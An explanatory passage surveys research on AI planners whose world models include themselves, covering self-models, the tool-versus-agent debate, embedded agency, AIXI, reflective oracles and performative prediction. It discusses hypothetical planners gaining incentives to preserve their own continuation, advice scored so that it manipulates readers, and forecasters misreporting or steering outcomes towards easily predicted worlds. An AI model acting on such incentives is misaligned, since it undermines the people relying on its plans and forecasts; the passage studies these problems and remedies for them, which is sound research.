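# AI planners whose world models include themselves

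## What does it mean for a world model to contain its planner?

An AI planner is a computer system that searches among possible plans and outputs the one it scores best. People or other programs then carry the plan out. To compare plans, the system has to predict the results of each, and whatever it uses to make those predictions is its world model. A route finder needs only a small world model, covering roads and traffic. A planner for agriculture or public health needs a much larger one, which may include the building where the planner runs, the people who read its plans and their later use of the planner. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have disagreed since at least 2011 about what follows from including a planner in its own world model. Some expect such a planner to favour plans that keep it in use. Others see no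 reason for a description of the planner to affect the ranking of plans differently from a description of any other object, such as a tractor.

### Planner, world model, search and score

Suppose a ministry of agriculture asks a planning service how to eradicate a crop pest within three years. The service generates candidate plans, such as spraying every field this spring, releasing sterile insects for several seasons, or paying farmers to leave infested land fallow. For each candidate, the world model predicts what the insects, the weather and the farmers would do. From that prediction the service computes a score, here the probability that no pest remains at the end of the third year. The plan search consists of generating candidates, predicting their results and ranking them by score. The service prints the top plan and stops.

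Let P be the set of candidate plans, M(p) the world model's prediction for a plan p, and S the score. The ideal output is the p in P that maximizes S(M(p)). Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange between the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, gives pseudocode for the same loop. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, then reports the action whose predicted outcome has the highest utility. (A real planner cannot try everything, so its output also depends on which plans its search reaches.) Karnofsky asked which part of the program Tallinn would worry about, and Tallinn picked the prediction function.

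Another candidate plan is to release sterile insects for a year, survey the fields, run the planning service again on the survey results, and follow the revised plan for the remaining two years. To score this plan, the world model has to predict how good the revised plan would be, so it has to represent something about the planner. The part of a world model that represents the planner is the self-model. *Tools want to become agents*, a blog post on planners that only give advice, argues more generally that a good plan uses the resources of whoever asked for it, including the planner itself. Its examples range from a plan that turns the planner into an autonomous system to one in which people merely consult it often.

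This can't happen inside a chess program, because its model holds only a board and the rules, and every plan it considers is a sequence of legal moves. No legal move unplugs the computer or buys a faster one. Extra computing power only lets the program search more board positions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the Go program AlphaGo as a planner but says it lacks "strategic awareness", because its models cover only the Go board. His rough test is whether a planner's model could answer certain questions roughly as well as people can, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The crop-pest service might well pass this test.

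### Five things a self-model may hold

A self-model can contain at least five kinds of facts, and the crop-pest service could have any one of them without the others.

A world model may represent its planner's output by predicting that a plan will come out and that people will read it. For example, it might predict that a document will reach the ministry on Monday and that pesticide dealers will raise their prices once the newspapers report what it recommends. To predict this, the model can treat the document as an event like any other, with no known origin. Even a route finder has some use for facts about its output. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the limits of advice-giving systems, points out that so many drivers follow route advice that they change the traffic. A route finder that allowed for this could represent its output without representing the servers it runs on.

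The model may also describe the procedure the search uses to choose. For example, the service's technical manual may be public, and the model may have learned from it that the search generates a set number of thousands of candidates, simulates each one, and picks the one with the highest probability. The model can then predict what the procedure would recommend for given survey results, just as it could for a rival firm's procedure. It need not contain any information about whether or where a machine is running the procedure.

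The model can also include the hardware and access on which the service depends, such as a data centre, a power line and a software licence. One candidate plan floods low-lying fields to drown the larvae, and the model predicts that the water will reach a data centre in the same valley. It can predict that without representing what the computers inside compute. A commenter under *Tools want to become agents* warns that, without this part of the model, the system could propose a plan that accidentally destroys the system itself, possibly before the plan has achieved its goal.

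Another part is later runs, which are future occasions when people use the same planner or an updated version of it. The two-stage plan needs only a crude entry for these, that a revised plan arrives in month twelve and that revised plans usually improve on the originals. The entry doesn't cover hardware, the search procedure or Monday's document.

The remaining element is indexical self-knowledge, the knowledge that a system described in the world model is the one doing the modelling. It is harder to see because it adds no new object to the model. Every fact so far can be a fact about "the service". Suppose the service takes in newspapers as data, and they report that the ministry may cancel its contract with the planning service after a row over costs. The world model lowers the probability of a second run, and the two-stage plan's score falls. All of this can happen without anything in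 the system identifying the service in the news as the system now making the predictions.

The term comes from philosophy, where indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. In the standard illustration, from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. Sider's teaching handout, *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, asks what changed in Perry's beliefs at that moment. Some belief must have changed, because he stopped following the trail, yet he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* treats Perry's account and David Lewis's as the two most prominent, and covers objections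 from philosophers who deny that self-locating beliefs form a distinctive category.

Whatever the right account of the distinction, writers on AI use it because it affects how a system behaves. *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper on language models, makes it part of the definition of situational awareness. A language model might know in detail how developers train and test models of its type, but it would not use those facts to get a high score on a safety test unless it also knew that it was such a model. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a system knows that certain systems should send their users regular updates but may send none because it does not know that it is one of them.

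A planner can also have indexical self-knowledge when its world model contains almost nothing else about it. For example, the operator could tell the service in its instructions that it is the system named in the ministry's contract, while its world model contains no manual, no address and no budget for a second run.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) arranges similar abilities into five progressive levels of situational awareness. At the lowest level, a system can identify itself as an AI. The next three are telling a test from real use, understanding its own training, and reasoning about what its outputs mean for its future existence, modification or deployment. The highest is predicting its own behaviour. The crop-pest service doesn't fit this order well. With the public manual in its world model, it could forecast what the service will recommend, which looks like the highest level, without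 recognising itself, as the lowest level requires. One could count the forecast as self-prediction only if the service knows that the behaviour is its own. The forecast and that knowledge would still be separate, and a planner might use the forecast alone.

### Instrumental incentives and terminal preferences

A preference is instrumental if something is wanted because it serves a further end, and terminal if it is wanted for its own sake. To tell which it is, we can take away the further end, or offer a substitute that serves it equally well, and see whether the preference remains. For example, a woman who has her car serviced every spring because she drives to work has an instrumental reason for looking after it, and she sells the car when she moves to a flat across the road from her office. Her neighbour has a terminal attachment to his late father's car, which he keeps in the garage,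 never drives, and would refuse to exchange for an identical one.

A planner's "preference" can simply mean that it scores some plans above others. Continuation means that the planner remains available, unmodified and in use for later runs. If the two-stage plan scores highest because a second run would improve the result, the search has an instrumental incentive for continuation. Keeping the service available raises the score, even though the score contains no term for the service. If the world model also included a rival service that would do the second run equally well at the same price, the incentive to keep this particular service would disappear. A terminal preference for continuation would remain, and it might also show up in plans that kept the service running after the pest had gone.

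The crop-pest score doesn't reward continuation in itself, so a terminal preference for it would have to come from somewhere else, such as how developers trained the system. Carlsmith makes the same distinction in his argument about power, which he bases on instrumental incentives. In a footnote, he sets aside systems that value power for its own sake.

### From tool AI to AI services

The question arose from a proposal for AI with no such preferences. In May 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tools" and "agents". The relevant part of his critique, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, which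 the user is free to ignore. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, based on existing data. An agent then executes the action, whereas a tool explains the calculation to a person. He argued that describing a tool as "wanting" something was a category error, and he saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone.

Tallinn had already asked in 2011 whether such a program could predict the effects of changes to its own source code and hardware. He doubted that a program without this ability would be much more powerful than its makers, but thought that one with it might make the changes unless something prevented it. Karnofsky thought that a program that only prints predictions needed no such safeguard. Tallinn agreed that no special mechanism was needed, but he thought the arrangement was unstable because anyone could connect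 a simple second program that acts on the predictions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He called the proposed systems planning oracles and objected that "show the user the best plan" hides most of the difficulty. The program must understand what the user wants, predict the world, search without trying every option, and explain the result. A plan may rest on reasons that no person can check, so a designer might require that the user understand it. The program then has to choose among explanations by predicting their effect on the reader, so its world model now includes both its output and the reader. A commenter on the reposted critique described a related difficulty more precisely. The prediction function could predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if this computation outputs it. The two predictions differ whenever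 people react to a plan in some way other than by following it.

The tool–agent distinction concerns what happens to a plan after the search, so it stops being useful when the self-model affects which plan the search ranks first. Karnofsky's loop would leave the two-stage plan unchanged, and a tool that reports its plans accurately could display it with "run this tool again in a year" as one of the steps. None of this shows that a planning oracle would favour its own continuation.

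Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes an engineering approach to the problem. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a task with limited resources in a limited time. A translation system, for example, could draw on vast knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still only translate text, so a broad world model does not by itself produce strategic behaviour. Drexler divides a design or planning service into similarly bounded parts: a conversational front end, a stage that turns wishes into specifications, and a core that generates, simulates and scores designs. Developers upgrade the parts from outside, and no part has the task of optimising its own structure. In his view, self-preservation is useful for goals that extend into the indefinite future but would be wasted effort for a bounded task.

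Drexler also addresses the worry about manipulation by changing how advice is scored. If the score is the expected result of giving the advice, the search favors wording that makes the client more likely to accept it. He proposes using the expected result given that the client accepts. This score does not depend on the probability of acceptance, so more persuasive wording does not raise it. He warns that competition between developers may still reward seductive advice.

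The crop-pest service fits his description rather well, with one question, one deadline and one answer. But three years leave time for a second run, and that run still adds to the two-stage plan even when the score is conditioned on the ministry's acceptance. A bounded task therefore removes many reasons for continuation, but not all of them. Those that remain may be as harmless as a doctor's reason for booking a follow-up visit, depending on how far a search would go to secure the second run.

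These exchanges raise two questions. The first is whether representing itself, in any of the five ways, gives a planner a preference for its own continuation, and if so, whether that preference is instrumental or terminal. Commenters under *Tools want to become agents* disagreed. One could not see how self-reflection would lead to goals and suspected the idea was anthropomorphic. Another replied that self-reflection at least lets the search consider paths that involve changing the system itself. The second question is whether a capable planner could do without a self-model. Tallinn's 2011 argument suggests that it would lose much of its power. Drexler holds that developers can use pressure for efficiency at a task to suppress modelling that the task does not need, and Steven Byrnes has proposed a "self-unaware" oracle, whose world model would give the system itself no special status.

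## How can a model represent the program that uses it?

A complete model of a world that contains the planner would have to include the planner. Because the planner stores the model, the model would also have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. For example, a complete model of the valley where the crop-pest service runs would include every bit on the data centre's disks, where that same model is stored.

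In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty in terms of size. (An "agent" in this literature is any system that chooses actions. A planner's action is its output.) An agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold an exact model of it. A fully detailed self-model alone would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room to model anything else. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei can keep the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy's thinking is part of the world she has to model.

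The size argument rules out a complete bit-by-bit copy, but it allows shorter descriptions. Such a description can include an instruction like "insert this whole description again here", and a program can stop expanding it once it has enough detail to answer a given question.

### Programs that contain their own source code

A program can have its own full source code without starting the regress again. An English instruction can show how this works: Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes an exact copy of it. A quine is a program that prints its own code in this way.

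The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, his second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that accepts a program's code and a further input x, there is a program e whose output on every x equals f(e, x). This means a designer can write a program as if it will be given its own code, and a program that behaves this way always exists.

A planner can have its own code without knowing what the code will do. If it runs the code to find out, the running copy soon reaches the step where it runs a copy of itself, and the process never finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the two-player version using matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's code to see what it will show,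 neither ever makes a move. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine could predict its opponent perfectly but could not do so while also playing the game.

A planner rarely needs to run itself in full. To score the two-stage pest plan, the service needs to estimate how much a second run would help. It could use the record of past second runs, or search a hundred candidates to guess what a search over many thousands would choose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone driving to a new city, who plans the route beforehand but not each step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. These self-models will sometimes be wrong, as will the service's model of the weather.

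### The program that does the opposite

Some predictions fail however good the self-model is. Suppose a program D contains a predictor and uses it to predict whether D will output 1. D then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. By the recursion theorem, a programmer can write D. Any predictor that always gives D a definite answer will therefore be wrong about D.

This is the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true", turned into a program. Logicians call the method diagonalisation, and Alan Turing used it to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An observer who keeps the forecast away from D has no such trouble, and can simply run D and watch. The contradiction arises only when the prediction feeds back into the thing predicted. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see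 the map and build so as to prove it wrong. (Forecasts that people read can also come true because people read them, which is a separate problem for planners.)

Few designers would build a planner to defy its own forecasts, like D, but D shows that no self-prediction method that always gives a definite answer works for every program that might contain it. A planner's self-model can still be accurate about many things.

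### Knowing one's own choice too well

An accurate self-prediction can prevent a planner from evaluating the plans it won't choose. A planner compares plans by predicting what would follow from each, though it will output only one. Suppose the world model includes the service's search procedure and predicts from it, with certainty, that the service will print the spraying plan. Printing the sterile-insect plan then has probability zero. The probability of a result given an action is P(result and action) / P(action), so for the sterile-insect plan it is 0/0, which is undefined.

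The five-and-ten problem shows that a logical agent can make the wrong choice, not just get stuck. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. The agent has its own code and the code of its small world, which pays out whatever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets x, and if the agent takes $10 it gets y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10.

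Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent would get $5. The second half would also be true because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

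Everything the agent proved is true in the logician's sense, but its belief about the $10 is useless for making a choice. More thinking won't correct that belief, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

Adding some uncertainty about the action removes the 0/0, but the predictions may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to have all the bad consequences of being damaged, so it keeps going left. A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the action's real consequences. This helps in many cases, but an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. For example, an employer who can read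 an applicant's code might overlook a tiny chance of random theft but would never hire an applicant who steals as a policy.

A designer can also avoid the problem by leaving the agent's choice out of the model. The model then has a blank for the agent's output, and the search fills in each candidate in turn. The crop-pest service already does this if its model M(p) predicts what follows from plan p without predicting whether the search would pick p. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a designer who separates the agent from the world in this way has already solved most of the problem, since an agent inside the world can't observe where it ends and the rest begins. The separation seems fairly easy to make for a planner with a single output channel, but it gets harder when the world contains other things that depend on the same procedure, such as a second copy of the planner.

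### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal agent, treats the agent as separate from its environment. The theory, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, defines an agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer program could generate. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward.

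AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It drops those that contradict the history so far and gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted mixture of these programs is called ξ (xi). To plan, AIXI uses ξ to average over the environment's possible replies at each future turn, and assumes it will choose the best available action at each of its own turns. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

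No computer can run AIXI exactly. Its mixture contains only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI isn't computable even in that sense, so it never appears in its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because the agent and the environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that AIXI assumes no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action after any history. A model built this way could predict that rewards will stop after a flood, but not that the flood will stop the computation that chooses the actions.

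### The grain of truth

Repairing AIXI means putting the agent among its own hypotheses, but those hypotheses leave out everything uncomputable, including AIXI itself. This is an obstacle because guarantees that an agent will learn usually require what the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth in 1993. The agent's starting beliefs must give positive probability to the process that actually produces its experience. If they do, its predictions converge on the truth as evidence comes in. The condition fails when that process includes AIXI or another AIXI agent.

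*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two players to explain why adding the missing agent to the list does not help. Each player has a list of strategies that the other might follow, and works out the best reply to it. If player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's list, we can add it. But that changes player 2's beliefs and so may change player 2's best strategy, and the new one may be missing from player 1's list. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that same list.

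Small lists of this kind are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also on the list. The hard part was finding such a list that includes every computable strategy.

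### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it, since those could contradict its answers just as D contradicts its predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it if it is allowed to answer some questions at random.

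A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program M and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may pick its answer at random. Suppose M queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If M output 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always return 1 and M would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If M output 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always return 0 and M would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent possibility is that the oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal chances, so M outputs 1 exactly half the time and a prediction of 50% is correct.

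An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions without simulating anyone. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, whose results have utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that computes these utilities and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. That probability averages more than one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent queries the oracle about E with p = 0.5 and takes the action that matches the answer. E may describe a world full of similar agents, each reasoning about the others, but the calculation still ends because every agent makes only one query. Fallenstein and colleagues show that when such agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads half the time.

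Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build the large list. Programs with a reflective oracle can compute a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole class. Some earlier theorems seemed to show that a rich class could not contain its own best replies. One of them assumed that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also has a deterministic strategy that picks only actions the randomising one makes reasonably likely. The new class does not satisfy that assumption. Agents that search for good replies by Thompson sampling (picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while) come close to equilibrium play even when they start without knowing that other players exist.

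### Agents that predict their own policy

A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can model other agents like itself, but it still chooses by searching through its own future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of that search with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has the environment mixture ξ and a second mixture, ζ (zeta), of policies that it might be following. It estimates the total reward from taking each available action and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate.

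Looking only one step ahead can still lead to better choices over time, because each choice improves a little on what ζ predicted. The choices enter the history, and ζ learns from the history to predict further improvements. Meulemans and colleagues note that this resembles MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict the results of its own search and so makes later searches more effective.

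Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their proof relied on assumptions that they had not shown could hold. One was that ζ includes Self-AIXI's actual policy, which is a grain-of-truth assumption. Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues independently used reflective oracles to show that these assumptions can hold.

Another assumption was that the agent's self-predictions are sensible even for situations it never gets into. Suppose the crop-pest service's self-model wrongly predicts that a second run would produce a useless plan. The two-stage plan then scores badly, the ministry never orders a second run, and nothing corrects the prediction. Wyeth and colleagues did not remove this assumption, and noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove it by making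 the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. They prove that the agent then comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in the long run, as long as the grain of truth holds.

Kim and Lee also describe an agent with no model of its environment. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest predicted total. It needs a grain of truth too, because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. So leaving out the world model does not remove self-reference when an agent's reward depends on its own later choices.

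### One sequence for actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself (ζ) separate from its beliefs about the environment (ξ). It updates ζ only on its actions and ξ only on what it observes. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to merge the two. Their joint AIXI predicts the whole history of actions and percepts (observations with their rewards) as one sequence, using a single mixture of programs weighted much as in AIXI. It then plans optimally from those predictions.

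Joint AIXI's own actions don't come from any program in the mixture, so none of its hypotheses generates the sequence it has to learn from. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about those actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

The test of this idea uses about the simplest environment there is. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the environment sends the same digit back. AIXI can learn this because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct replies never falls below some fixed positive number. For the joint mixture, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which that probability falls to zero, so the mixture never fully learns the pattern.

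Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter found a small repair, Solomonoff normalisation, which divides each of these probabilities by their sum. With that change, the predicted probability of the correct reply converges to one in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance in them, but the question is open. Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that fool it, so the failure shows that a guarantee is missing but leaves the agent's actual behaviour unknown.

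### One's own choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture, but they construct its hypotheses so that the grain of truth holds. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which describes the agent's policy and its environment together. The mixture predicts both the agent's next action and its next percept, and each updates the weights. If the agent takes an action that is likely under universe A and unlikely under universe B, A gains weight, so the agent learns something about its environment from its own behaviour.

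This matters most when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In A, the agent and its neighbour each cooperate nine times out of ten. In B, each cooperates one time in ten. Before acting, the agent gives the neighbour a 50% chance of cooperating. If it considers cooperating and treats that as evidence, the probability of A rises to 0.9, and the neighbour's chance of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it considers defecting, the chance is 18%. The agent's choice doesn't affect the neighbour, but it is evidence about which universe the agent is in.

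The extreme case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under evidential decision theory, the agent rates an action by the payoff it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The copy will do the same thing, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates. Under causal decision theory, the agent rates an action only by what the action causes. Its choice can't affect the copy, so the copy has the same probability q of cooperating whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so the agent defects.

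The evidential argument can work even if the copy is inexact. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so the agent should cooperate whenever s is above 0.75. The neighbour in the example matches with probability 0.82, so the agent should cooperate.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about which facts should count in a choice, and giving an agent a self-model does not settle the disagreement. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents can represent copies of themselves, but they follow causal decision theory and would defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it opens new routes to cooperation, and partly because today's large AI models predict what tends to follow what and are hard to adapt to causal questions. They also prove that the usual preference for short hypotheses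 always makes beliefs about the agent and its environment depend on each other. A universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different programs, so it starts with more weight. If the two sets of beliefs were independent, their agent would act like an agent that keeps itself out of its model.

The five-and-ten problem returns here in a mild form. The evidential calculation is defined only if the agent gives every action some positive probability, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. A broad enough set of hypotheses guarantees this and so avoids dividing zero by zero. But as in the cosmic-ray example, the resulting prediction may still be poor.

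In all of these theories, the reward comes from outside the self-model. Adding the agent to its own hypotheses changes what it expects and what it learns from its choices, but not what it tries to maximise. For example, if two neighbouring ministries each bought the crop-pest service, an evidential planner could treat its own recommendation as evidence of what the other ministry's copy will recommend, but it would still try to maximise the probability that no pest remains.

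### What the theory leaves open for real planners

Planners on real computers have limited time and memory, and none of these results was designed for them. Agents with a reflective oracle know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues bring this somewhat closer to practice by showing that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce better and better approximations that eventually settle on the right answers. But the program can't tell how close it is at any moment. The theory also requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players but more sensible for one agent modelling itself and its surroundings.

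A limited planner is also likely to be uncertain about what follows from things it already knows. It may have its full source code and still not know what the code will output, just as a person may know the rules of arithmetic but not the thousandth digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Simply updating on each new proof does not work well, since the beliefs can swing back and forth without settling. Logical induction, a 2016 approach that Demski and Garrabrant describe as an early attempt, requires only that a reasoner avoid bets whose flaws it could find quickly.

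Self-improvement is another gap. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI with reflective oracles, but say it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat changes that make it smarter, since such an agent gains nothing from faster hardware. The crop-pest service might gain a lot from faster hardware, but it would have to forecast its own later runs from track records and small trial searches, and no theorem here limits how wrong those forecasts could be.

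## What happens when a planner predicts the effects of its own output?

Suppose the crop-pest service recommends a sterile-insect programme that farmers can join, and publishes its estimate of the programme's chance of success. If the published estimate is at least 0.5, enough farmers join that the programme succeeds with probability 0.9. If the estimate is lower, few join and the probability is 0.05. Announcing 0.3 would make the actual probability 0.05, and announcing 0.6 would make it 0.9, so both estimates would be wrong.

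Researchers call such predictions performative. Let f(p) be the real probability of success after the service announces p. A fixed point is a prediction that is accurate after people react to it, so f(p) = p. The farmers example has two fixed points, 0.05 and 0.9. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three. A newspaper's AI announces the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the reader response that the paper assumes, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

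There may also be no fixed point. If a high announcement made the farmers complacent, the probability of success might be 0.2 after any announcement of 0.5 or higher, but 0.7 after any lower one. Every announcement would then be wrong. This can happen only because f jumps at 0.5. If small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the result, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

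### Scoring a forecast that changes the result

Both fixed points in the farmers example are accurate, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one the service should announce. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the service announces p and the real probability is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². At a fixed point p equals q, so this reduces to q(1 − q), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at the lower fixed point and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at the higher one. No other announcement has an error below 0.0475, so selecting for accuracy favours announcing a 5% chance of success. That announcement would be honest, but it would be selected only because near-certain failure is easier to forecast than likely success. Few farmers would then join, and the programme would probably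 fail.

If the ministry selects forecasts by their outcomes, it will favour announcing success. But 0.5 and 0.99 lead to the same outcome as 0.9, since each persuades the farmers to join. The ministry could instead consider only the fixed points and pick the one with the better outcome, which here is 0.9. This is harder when people disagree about which outcome is better. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi and Johannes, discusses oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. They object that if we ask an oracle to choose the fixed point that is better for humanity, we again face the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which people had hoped to avoid by using oracles. They also worry that selecting for accuracy could favour worlds in which everyone is dead, since life is fairly chaotic and such worlds may be the most predictable. To bring that about, an oracle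 would need far more influence than a pest forecast has.

The announcement with the lowest expected error may not be a fixed point. Suppose more farmers join as the announced chance of success, p, rises, so that the real probability is 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected squared error is 0.24. Announcing certain success raises the real probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected error to 0.2. A service selected for accuracy would therefore announce that success is certain, although one in five such programmes would fail.

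Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes when its predictions can't affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when predictions do affect outcomes, for every strictly proper rule there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. They also showed that, for smooth responses drawn at random, a best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. This is because a very small misreport barely reduces accuracy but may move the outcome towards something easier to predict.

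For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, given a limit on how strongly reports affect outcomes. These rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them might predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. They still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the average Euclidean distance between the reported and real probabilities was 0.10, but real audiences may respond quite differently.

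### Forecasts about plans nobody carries out

When forecasts determine which plan people carry out, a forecaster has another way to gain from a false report. Suppose spraying would work with probability 0.6 and doing nothing with probability 0.05, and the ministry pays a forecaster for accuracy on whichever plan it carries out. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry sprays and the expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster says that spraying never works, the ministry does nothing, so nobody tests that false forecast, and the accurate forecast for doing nothing has an expected squared error of only 0.0475.

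*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this problem to Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't in general rely on such forecasts to find the best action. The decision maker could choose every action with some small probability, so that any false forecast might be exposed, but the smaller that probability, the more training the forecaster needs. Another remedy lets the forecaster choose the action and rewards it in proportion to the result, but this again selects for outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses several predictors in zero-sum competition, where each gains only what the others lose. If a plan is easy to predict, it is easy for all of them to predict, so none gains an advantage by steering the ministry towards it.

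### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up develops a machine meant only to forecast events, from the weather to politics. An intern worries that if everyone uses the machine to make decisions, it will affect the events it forecasts.

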